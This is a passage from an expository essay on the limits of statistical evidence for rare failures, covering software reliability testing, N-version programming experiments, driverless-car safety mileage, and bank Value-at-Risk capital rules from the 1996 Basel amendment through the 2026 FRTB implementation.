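| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not think this would help much in practice. Nobody can slow down a flight-control computer to make it testable, slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone still has to check the answers. But the approach suits a reactor protection system, which rarely has to act and has a modest reliability target. If each simulated incident took ten minutes, 4,603 of them would take 32 days.

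Computers have since become much faster. Ashmore's test environment ran 320 tests per second on each core, spending most of the time on the oracle. At that speed, one core runs 4.61 million tests in about four hours. He also estimated that a 32-core machine could try every possible input of a small program within a day, such as one that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags. Exhaustive testing removes the need for an operational profile. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that such long tests have become feasible, but they expect doubts about the test equipment and the oracle to set the limit instead.

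### Even odds of another equal period

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and its failure rate λ is constant but unknown. An observer with no prior information might start by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives each rate a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over those weights gives

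P(no failure for a further t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running another 10,000 is 1 in 11, and its chance of running another million is about 1 in 1,000. Even odds of another billion hours without failure require a billion hours already observed without failure. The result agrees with the rule of three, since the same weights put 95% of the probability on rates below 3/t₀.

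Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume all failure rates are equally plausible. They therefore also worked backwards. They supposed that an observer sees only 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the program has a 50% chance of lasting another million, then calculated what the observer must have believed before the test. In one of their examples, the observer already gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised that to 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief.

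Such a belief could come from the development method's track record. Suppose that n earlier products built the same way all met the requirement, and the assessor began with no opinion of the method. The probability that the next product will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new product falls short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

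Very reliable software does exist. The Bell system's telephone switches in the United States were reportedly down for three minutes a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers could only establish this reliability by running many copies of the software for years.

### What a second channel adds

Hardware engineers get high reliability from ordinary parts by duplicating them. Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given demand. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1 in a million. Thousands of tests on each channel would then seem to support a claim that would otherwise need millions of tests.

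Without independence, very little of this is certain. Call the two failures A and B. Every demand on which both channels fail is also a demand on which A occurs, so the joint probability can't exceed P(A), and for the same reason it can't exceed P(B). In general,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

These limits are named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For the two channels, they give a range from 0 to 0.001. The true value could be 0.001 if both channels run the same defective program. An assessor who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore guarantee only 0.001, the same bound as for one channel.

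Claims in between need evidence about the dependence. The joint probability equals P(A) times the chance that the second channel fails when the first does. To claim 1 in 100,000, the assessor must show that this chance is at most 1%. At 95% confidence, that takes 299 demands on which the first channel fails and the second works. The first channel fails about once in 1,000 demands, so collecting those 299 takes about 299,000 demands. Measuring the dependence therefore takes about as much testing as bounding the pair's failure probability directly, which needs about 300,000 demands.

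Butler and Finelli make the same point about three versions of a program that vote on each output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli put it between 0 and about 1 in 100. Their upper limit is looser than it needs to be, because a wrong vote takes at least two failures, so wrong votes can be at most one and a half times as frequent as a single version's failures. This lowers the limit only to about 1 in 200, and voting could still be less reliable than using one version alone.

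A long test may not reveal that versions tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran the system for a century would most likely see no joint failures. The tester might then conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

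In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Before 1986, many arguments for the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. That year, Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to test this assumption, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

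Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The problem came from an aerospace company. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

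That produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same million random cases. They checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests, and counted a failure whenever any of 241 results differed from its output.

The individual programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, but they did so on 1,255. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 where 2.33 would have been enough. The gap was proportionally wider for cases on which three or more programs failed. Given the programs' failure rates, independence implies less than one such case in the million, but there were 704,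 including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed on every case where the second did, so the joint failures from this fault reached the Fréchet limit.

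Copying doesn't seem a likely explanation, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Littlewood and Strigini describe another cause, which applies even when the programmers have no contact. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that other programs may fail on it too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and the rest never cause failures. Each program then has a pfd of 0.001. The probability that two programs both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times what independence predicts.

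Knight and Leveson acknowledged the limits of their result. They had studied one application, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others shared. They did not claim that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the main finding. Littlewood and Strigini read the experiments as showing that diversity helps, but by much less than independence would imply.

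The method was never common outside safety-critical work, because writing a program N times costs about N times as much. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. The difficult inputs are still as difficult, though, and versions written by the same model may also share the mistakes that model tends to make.

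### What to claim beyond the reach of tests

Researchers on all sides of the debate accept that feasible testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. They disagree about what engineers and regulators should do instead.

In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who regard probabilities for design faults as unobtainable. These practitioners think that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. They want better methods of assurance that don't involve numbers. NASA's shuttle managers, with their figure of 1 in 100,000, are a good example of what worries them.

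The civil aviation industry chose to certify software by how its makers develop it. The drafters of its software standard, DO-178B, considered methods for estimating the probability of errors but didn't trust any of them enough to set a numerical requirement. Instead, they gave guidelines on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then certifying by another, insufficient method. Some readers called that a caricature. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend the standard, reasoning that regulators can't be wrong not to require an impossible proof.

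The approach has a decent record, and Ashmore takes the large amount of safety-critical software in service as evidence that it works. But following good practice doesn't establish how reliable a particular product is. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508, a widely used functional-safety standard, still didn't agree on what they could claim after following it. Nobody was collecting basic evidence either, such as how often formally proved properties turned out to be false.

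Leaving the number out can also distort other decisions. In Ashmore's example, an accident happens if a software component and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical part has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the third part has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the analyst treats the software as practically perfect, the third part appears to be the main risk. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the chance that both it and the mechanical part fail is 1 in 10,000, assuming their failures are independent. That makes the pair ten times as likely as the third part to cause an accident.

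Littlewood and Strigini would state whatever failure probability the evidence supports, say how confident they are in it, and design the rest of the system to tolerate it. British nuclear guidelines took this approach by telling assessors never to assume a probability of failure on demand lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Many readers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with a universal limit of about this size. They deny setting one, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

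The misreading persisted into 2025, when a contributor to a system-safety mailing list wrote that the 1993 paper had ruled out statistical evidence for the top three of the four safety levels in common use. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, disputed that account of the paper. The contributor's claim is too strong for systems that act only on demand, because the least strict of those three levels requires a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 100, which about 300 failure-free tests support at 95% confidence.

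The case for modest numbers is strongest where engineers can design a plant around them. A regulator who licenses a system accepts some probability of failure, whether or not anyone states it. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that the other two camps disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about probabilities. But some systems, such as the flight controls of a modern airliner, need a lower probability of failure than these modest numbers. Society must then either do without the system or openly accept a larger unproven risk, and Littlewood and Strigini regard that choice as political.

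Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, needed a pfd no worse than 1 in a billion, compared with 1 in 10 million for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows how much even a small chance that such claims are wrong can raise the risk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model who knows nothing else faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the models whose certification was wrong. Safe operation under strict monitoring then gradually lowers this upper bound on the risk.

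Strigini adds that a second, weaker claim can help. If the manufacturer can show that even a wrongly certified model has an accident probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the passenger's bound falls to about 1 in 100,000. Regulators therefore have a good reason to want evidence that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. The benefit shrinks as the record of safe flights grows.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

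Driverless cars put the zero-failure bound in front of a wider public. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a test, with a failure probability of 1.09 in 100 million, the formula for 95% confidence gives

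n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles without a fatality.

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 is 2.75. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Cars that match human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing this test. Cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Deaths are therefore likely during any realistic test, and a comparison that allows for them takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars 20% safer than humans would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it with 95% confidence. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

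Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with 11 crashes, two of them involving injuries and none fatal. With no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound on the fatality rate was 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the rate for human drivers. Trained operators sat behind the wheel ready to take over, so even that bound applied to the cars and operators together.

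For larger fleets, the bound depends on the mileage and on how many fatal crashes have occurred. The table gives the 95% upper bound on fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Fatal crashes are a better unit than deaths because deaths in the same crash aren't independent.

| Miles driven | No fatal crashes | One fatal crash | Five fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| 275 million | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
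| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.05 |

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still be almost three times as deadly as human drivers. After a billion miles, even five fatal crashes would leave the upper bound on the fleet's death rate slightly below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Strigini mentions a far stricter target of one death per 10 billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles without a death to demonstrate.

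Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, only 3.9 million injury-free miles are needed to show that software matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Using the human ratio of about 70 reported injuries per death to estimate the software's death rate could be misleading, because software might avoid most minor collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation. Without an assumption about the ratio, a bound on the rate of serious crashes gives only the same bound for fatal ones.

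The mileage must also come from the conditions in which the cars will operate. Miles on dry city streets are weak evidence of safety in snow or on fast rural roads, and the human figure covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles. The human rate also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. After each software update, it is unclear whether the earlier miles still count.

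A car's safety record also depends on any remote staff who help it out of difficult situations, so a company that reduces the staff can't assume that the old bound still holds. Steiner (2026), in *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*, argues that nobody has sufficiently shown cars to be truly self-driving, even within limited areas and conditions. Participants in a meeting of IFIP WG 10.4, an international working group on dependable computing, reached the same view.

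## How banks set capital against losses they cannot model, from 1996

A bank's trading desk learns every evening whether the previous day's forecast held, whereas a fleet of driverless cars may need decades on the road before its record supports a useful bound. A bank's risk manager also starts with a probability, usually 1%, and estimates the loss that has that chance of being exceeded, while a reactor engineer starts with a bad outcome, such as a core melt, and estimates its probability.

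### Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank should exceed with only a stated probability over a stated period. If the one-day 99% VaR of a portfolio is $2 million, the bank should lose more than $2 million on about 1 trading day in 100, but VaR does not measure how much more.

There are two common ways to estimate VaR from past returns. The simpler one assumes that returns follow a normal curve. Suppose a $100 million portfolio has daily returns that average about zero, with a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. On a normal curve, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the one-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million.

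The other method, historical simulation, uses no curve. The bank calculates what the portfolio it holds today would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, then ranks the results. Since 1% of 500 is five, the fifth-largest loss is roughly the 99% VaR. Danielsson (2025), in *Financial Risk Forecasting*, states the method's assumption that history repeats itself and tomorrow's return will be one of those already in the window. The forecast therefore leaves out the possibility of a crisis if none occurred during the window.

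Both estimates are uncertain even when their assumptions hold. With 250 daily returns from a normal distribution, the 99% loss taken from the ranked list has a standard error of about 10%. Estimating the standard deviation and multiplying it by 2.33 reduces that error to about 4.5%, but only because the analyst has assumed the shape of the tail.

### Three times the forecast

A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mainly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses before its lenders and depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, sets international standards for how much capital a bank must have. Its *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) extended those standards to losses from changes in market prices, starting at the end of 1997. Compliance became mandatory in the United States on 1 January 1998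 (Federal Register, 1996).

The amendment let banks use their own models but required them to calculate a 99% VaR over ten trading days. The main part of a bank's capital charge was the larger of today's VaR and a multiplier times the average VaR of the past 60 days. The multiplier was at least 3, and supervisors could raise it to 4 if the model performed badly.

The ten-day VaR for the $100 million portfolio is about $7.4 million, which is the one-day figure multiplied by √10 (about 3.16). This scaling is correct if daily returns are independent and equally volatile. With a multiplier of 3, the bank needs about $22 million of capital.

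GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* gives the reasoning behind the factor of 3. The factor provided a cushion against market breaks and other events that nobody had yet observed, without requiring banks to model them. It was therefore a judgement, much like the safety factor on a beam, though comparisons with banks' actual trading results suggested that 3 was enough. Supervisors also relied heavily on stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in an imagined crisis.

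### Stahl's argument for three

In 1997, Gerhard Stahl offered a mathematical justification. Suppose the bank knows the standard deviation σ of its returns but not the shape of their distribution. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any quantity with a finite variance can stray far from its average:

P(a move of at least kσ in either direction) ≤ 1/k².

If the distribution is symmetric, at most half of that probability can be on the loss side, so

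P(a loss of at least kσ) ≤ 1/(2k²).

Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives k² = 50, or k ≈ 7.07. The 99% loss for any symmetric distribution is therefore at most 7.07 standard deviations, which is 3.04 times the normal curve's 2.33. A bank that calculates VaR from a normal curve and triples it has almost enough capital to cover the largest 99% loss possible for a symmetric distribution with the same standard deviation. For the portfolio, that loss is $22.4 million, and the capital is $22.1 million.

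A portfolio reaches the limit exactly if it has a 1% chance of losing 7.07σ, a 1% chance of gaining 7.07σ and a 98% chance of no change. No real portfolio behaves like that, so knowing more about the shape of the distribution tightens the limit. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) calculates the limit under several assumptions.

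| What the bank knows, besides σ | Largest possible 99% loss | Ratio to the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance only | 9.95σ | 4.3 |
| Symmetric | 7.07σ | 3.0 |
| Single-peaked | 6.59σ | 2.8 |
| Symmetric and single-peaked | 4.71σ | 2.0 |
| Normal | 2.33σ | 1.0 |

The first row is a problem for the rule. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, present Stahl's argument without assuming symmetry and find ratios broadly between 3 and 4 for tail probabilities from 1% to 5%. But at the 1% the rule uses, the ratio is 4.3, more than even the maximum multiplier. Portfolios containing options are often far from symmetric. For example, a bank that sells insurance against a crash collects small premiums most of the time and occasionally suffers a very large loss.

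The bound also requires the process to have a finite variance. Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom is so heavy-tailed that it has none, and its 99% loss is 31.8 times its scale parameter. An analyst might not notice that the variance is not finite, because any finite list of returns has a standard deviation, whether or not the process behind it does.

The assumption more likely to fail in practice is that σ is known and constant. If returns stay normal but their standard deviation triples, the 99% loss also triples and uses up the whole cushion, leaving no margin for error about the shape of the tail. Stahl's bound also applies only to the 99% loss, so losses on the remaining 1% of occasions can exceed it.

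### Checking the forecast against 250 days

Supervisors check the models by backtesting, or comparing each day's VaR with what the bank then gained or lost. A loss larger than the VaR is an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) has supervisors count the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

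A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises by an amount that grows from 0.40 for five exceptions to 0.85 for nine. The bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. Ten or more exceptions put it in the red zone, and the multiplier rises to 4 almost automatically.

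The increases in the multiplier are meant to restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. On a normal curve, the 99% loss is about 13% larger than the 98% loss, so the multiplier of 3 rises by 13%, or about 0.40. The committee acknowledged that fat tails would call for a larger increase.

With so few exceptions to count, chance has a large effect on which zone a bank falls into. The committee published the probabilities, assuming that the days are independent.

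| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions falls in the green zone about 44% of the time. Lowering the boundary would catch more of these models, but it would also penalise more of the accurate ones, which already have an 11% chance of leaving the green zone by bad luck. The committee said that no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so it used three zones.

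More data helps, though slowly. With 1,000 days of data and a boundary set by the same rule, the model with a 2% rate would have about a 10% chance of a green result. Collecting that much data takes four years, during which the portfolio, the markets and the model will probably have changed.

The assumption that days are independent is also doubtful, because bad days tend to come together. A contributor to *Panel Discussion* cited the new rule's treatment of a year as 250 independent experiments as an example of how hard it is to set a standard for a good model. The Basel Committee knew that a sudden change in the markets could produce many exceptions with a single cause. In that case, a supervisor might simply tell the bank to update its model, but only under "the most extraordinary circumstances".

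Even so, banks can test their forecasts in a way that fields with rare accidents cannot. A bank makes 250 forecasts a year and learns the result of each within a day, while core melts are too rare to settle whether an estimate of their probability was right. A model with a 3% exception rate has only a 1 in 8 chance of a green result in its first year and, if the years are independent, about a 1 in 60 chance of two in a row.

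However, backtesting checks only the one-day 99% loss, while supervisors rely on capital that is supposed to cover three times the ten-day loss. The committee rejected a ten-day test because banks change their positions too much in ten days. A year also has only 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to learn much about a loss that should be rare. The multiplier of three therefore remains a judgement that backtesting does not check.

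### A rule that rewards low numbers

The bank chooses its own VaR model, and a lower VaR lets it hold less capital. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) argued that most VaR methods then in use underestimated the risk, and that the capital rule gave banks a reason to keep using them.

Suppose a portfolio's returns follow Student's t with five degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that analysts often fit to market data. A bank that uses this distribution gets a 99% VaR about 12% higher than a bank that uses a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Since the multiplier is the same, its capital requirement is also 12% higher. The bank using the normal distribution has exceptions on 1.5% of days and still has about a two in three chance of a green result.

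A bank can also choose positions whose risk VaR doesn't capture. Take a trade with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise no gain or loss. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the loss falls within the worst 1% of outcomes, which VaR leaves out. Two such trades that fail independently have a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR is $100 million. Here, spreading money across independent trades raises the measured risk. Danielsson and Zhou conclude that banks can easily under-report VaR on purpose without breaking the rules.

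The pfd of a protection system is harder to game in this way. Its maker may want a low estimate but can't rearrange the system every day to suit the assessor's method.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst day on record

Four years of trading give about 1,000 daily returns, so a bank estimating its one-in-1,000 daily loss has roughly one relevant observation. A normal curve gives a poor estimate, because very large moves happen much more often than it predicts, as *Alternatives to the Standard Market Risk Model* notes. Danielsson and colleagues recommended fitting a separate curve to the tail.

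Extreme value theory supplies the curve. For a wide range of distributions, the losses above a high enough threshold u follow approximately the same formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(loss exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β determines how far losses typically go past the threshold. The shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly larger losses become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), and the probability falls by the same factor for each extra dollar of loss. When ξ is positive, the probability falls much more slowly. At ξ = 0.5 or above, the variance is infinite, so Stahl's argument no longer applies. When ξ is negative, losses have a maximum possible size.

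To find the loss x that a bank exceeds with a small probability q, the analyst also needs the share of days ζ on which losses pass the threshold:

x = u + (β/ξ) × [(ζ/q)^ξ − 1].

Suppose β is 1% and losses exceed 2% of the portfolio on 50 of 1,000 days, so u is 2% and ζ is 0.05. The next table gives the loss for three values of the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 1,000 | 1 day in 100,000 |
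|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.9% | 7.9% | 24.5% |
| 0.4 | 4.3% | 11.5% | 74.9% |

The shape hardly matters for the 1-in-100 loss, where the bank has about ten observations. Changing it nearly doubles the 1-in-1,000 loss and raises the 1-in-100,000 loss sevenfold. A real fit would change β along with ξ, which would narrow the gap between the rows somewhat. But 50 large losses are too few to show which row is right. If the best estimate of ξ is 0.2, its standard error is about 0.17, so both 0 and 0.4 fit the data reasonably well. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take nearly 600 large losses, or about 46 years of trading.

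The analyst could get more observations by lowering the threshold, but the formula is accurate only far out in the tail. At any threshold, the calculation assumes that the 1-in-100,000 loss follows the same pattern as the losses already seen. AI researchers who extrapolate from common model outputs to very rare ones need a similar assumption.

Extreme value theory is still better than a normal curve here, because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. Assuming normality gives a single precise figure for the 1-in-100,000 loss, whereas the generalised Pareto formula shows that the data are consistent with anything from a bad day to the loss of most of the portfolio.

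### Should banks use the number at all?

While banks prepared for the new rules, Philippe Jorion, a finance professor, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an options trader who later wrote *The Black Swan*, argued over whether VaR was worth using.

In *Risk2*, Jorion (1996) wrote that a run of disasters with derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) had shown that companies needed better control of their financial risks. Value at risk (VaR) gave them a uniform measure of those risks. He accepted that VaR numbers have estimation error, which he called the risk in value at risk, but still thought the tool indispensable.

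Taleb objected to the comparison with engineering. In *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (Derivatives Strategy, 1996), he said that engineers can rely on models because the models capture physical relationships very well. He said that models in the social sciences rest on strong assumptions, and that economists had long known that mathematics has a different meaning in those fields.

After Jorion criticised the interview, Taleb (1997) replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* that they agreed on many core points and differed mainly in their conclusions. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted to suspend the current version as "potentially dangerous malpractice", though he said he was not against quantitative risk management in general.

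Both men accepted that the VaR figure could be wrong, so its usefulness depends largely on what people do with it. A manager who had no idea how much a trading desk could lose is probably better off with a rough figure. But a bank may also use VaR as a limit, and the figure then affects how much risk the desk takes. If a desk with a $100 million portfolio has a one-day VaR limit of $2.33 million, and the measured standard deviation halves during a quiet year, the desk can double its portfolio to $200 million without breaching the limit. If it does, then when volatility returns to its old level, its losses will be twice as large as they would have been with the original portfolio.

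Jorion's remedy works if managers give the supplementary methods enough weight to stop the desk from growing. Taleb's works if managers become more careful when they have no VaR number, but the derivatives disasters that worried Jorion are some evidence that they don't.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, as the credit crisis began, Goldman Sachs announced that its flagship hedge fund, GEO, had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained, "We were seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves ..." (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2011, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*).

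On a normal curve, a daily loss that large has a probability of about 3 in 10¹³⁸, so a trader should expect to wait around 10¹³⁵ years for one. The universe is a little over 10¹⁰ years old. The sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong, since under Bayes' rule even a tiny prior probability for some other model would outweigh a likelihood this small.

Fatter tails partly explain these losses. If returns follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom and have the standard deviation the model assumed, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years. If days are independent, two such losses on consecutive days would come only about once in 20 million years, so the tail was probably not the model's only mistake. The days were not independent, and the standard deviation had risen far above the estimate.

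That second mistake comes from estimating risk with data from a calm period. Suppose a bank sets its VaR after a quiet year, at 2.33 standard deviations, and the standard deviation then doubles. The same VaR is now only 1.16 standard deviations. Even if returns are perfectly normal, losses exceed it on 12% of days, and exceptions rise from 2.5 a year to about 31, when ten are enough to put the bank in the red zone. A model that uses a year of past returns adjusts slowly, since after a month about eleven-twelfths of its data still come from the quiet period.

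Backtesting gives little warning of this. The green results from a quiet year are correct, because the forecasts did cover 99% of the days supervisors tested. The ageing pressure sensors posed the same problem, but a bank discovers the change within weeks. Whether it still has enough capital by then depends on the size of the first losses.

Goldman Sachs had a similar surprise in January 2015, when Switzerland's central bank abandoned its cap on the franc's value against the euro without warning. Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, called the result a "20-plus standard deviation" occurrence, according to the economist John Kay. The exchange rate had barely moved while the bank was enforcing the cap, so its measured standard deviation was tiny. The data gave no information about what would happen when the cap ended. An analyst could have learned of that danger from the news, but not by fitting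 a better curve to the exchange rate.

The best case for daily figures also came from the crisis, at the same bank. In December 2006, Goldman began to see signs in its indicators, including VaR, that something was slightly wrong, and decided to look more closely. Viniar told reporters that the firm looked at the profit and loss of its businesses every day. The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009) reports that when mortgage securities collapsed in the summer of 2007, Goldman was not losing billions of dollars on them, as other firms were. Taleb, however, was calling VaR "a fraud" by the time that article appeared.

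The mortgage episode supports Jorion, in that managers used VaR alongside other information and acted before they could be certain. But it is a single firm's account of its own success, and other banks also had VaR models and daily profit figures. Taleb's warning fits the wider outcome better. In explaining why the rules changed, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) acknowledges that they had not left banks with enough capital to absorb their market losses.

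### The rules in 2026

The Basel Committee first added a second VaR, calculated from a period of market stress. It then replaced VaR as the main measure in a new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it adopted in January 2016 and finished revising in January 2019.

Banks that use their own models must now calculate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. For the trade with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million, VaR was zero, but expected shortfall is $36 million (0.9/2.5 × $100 million). The expected shortfall of two such trades together can't exceed the sum of their individual expected shortfalls. This property allows the measure to be expressed as the worst-case average loss over a set of models.

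For ordinary portfolios, the new measure gives a similar figure to the old one. On a normal distribution, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. On Student's t with five degrees of freedom, it is about 5% higher than the VaR. Expected shortfall is harder to backtest, because the bank has to check the size of the worst losses as well as their number, and a year contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%. Banks therefore still backtest by counting VaR exceptions.

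The choice of data probably matters more. A bank must base its expected shortfall on a twelve-month period that would have been severe for its current portfolio, searching back at least as far as 2007. This addresses the problem of relying on data from calm periods, provided the next crisis is no worse than those on record. The minimum multiplier is now 1.5, half the old one, but it applies to an estimate already based on a severe period.

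The framework also requires a bank to hold more capital when it has too little data on a risk factor, such as an interest rate or a share price. A bank can include a factor in its main model only if it has found enough verifiable prices for it over the past twelve months. For any other factor, it must calculate a loss under stress and add that to its capital requirement. In a reactor risk analysis, by contrast, leaving out a poorly understood accident lowers the estimated risk. The extra capital still covers only factors that somebody has identified.

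Governments have been slow to put the framework into force. It was originally due to start in January 2022. Canada and Japan have implemented it. The United Kingdom plans to apply the standard formulas from 2027, but its rules for banks' own models will not take effect until 1 January 2028. A&O Shearman's *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026* notes that firms can keep using their existing models until then. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 that departs from the Basel standard and has no clear starting date.

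The European Union postponed the rules twice, to January 2027, and in June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary relief for the first three years, until the end of 2029. It worried that stricter rules than their competitors faced would put European banks at a disadvantage. Under the relief, banks will need fewer price observations to include a risk factor in the main model. The capital charge for factors with too little data had turned out larger than expected, partly because so few banks worldwide had adopted the new models that data vendors had little reason to fill the gaps.

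The relief also weakens some of the checks. Under the Basel standard, a trading desk must keep passing a test of how well its risk model explains its actual profits and losses, or go back to the standard formula. Several desks had trouble passing, though not necessarily because their models were bad. In the EU, the results will not directly affect capital until 2030. Banks may also run their internal models weekly instead of daily.

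Finally, a bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new rules can offset the increase with its own multiplier, recalculated every quarter. To qualify, it compares its requirements under the old and new rules as of 31 March 2027, and it can't start using the multiplier later, according to *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026). The old calculation will still largely determine how much capital such a bank needs, even though the new one was supposed to correct it.

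## Taking the worst case over a set of plausible models

VaR and expected shortfall are calculated from a single probability model of losses. An analyst who doesn't trust any single model can use several and judge each decision by the model that makes it look worst. Economists and mathematicians developed much of the theory behind this rule in the 1980s and 1990s.

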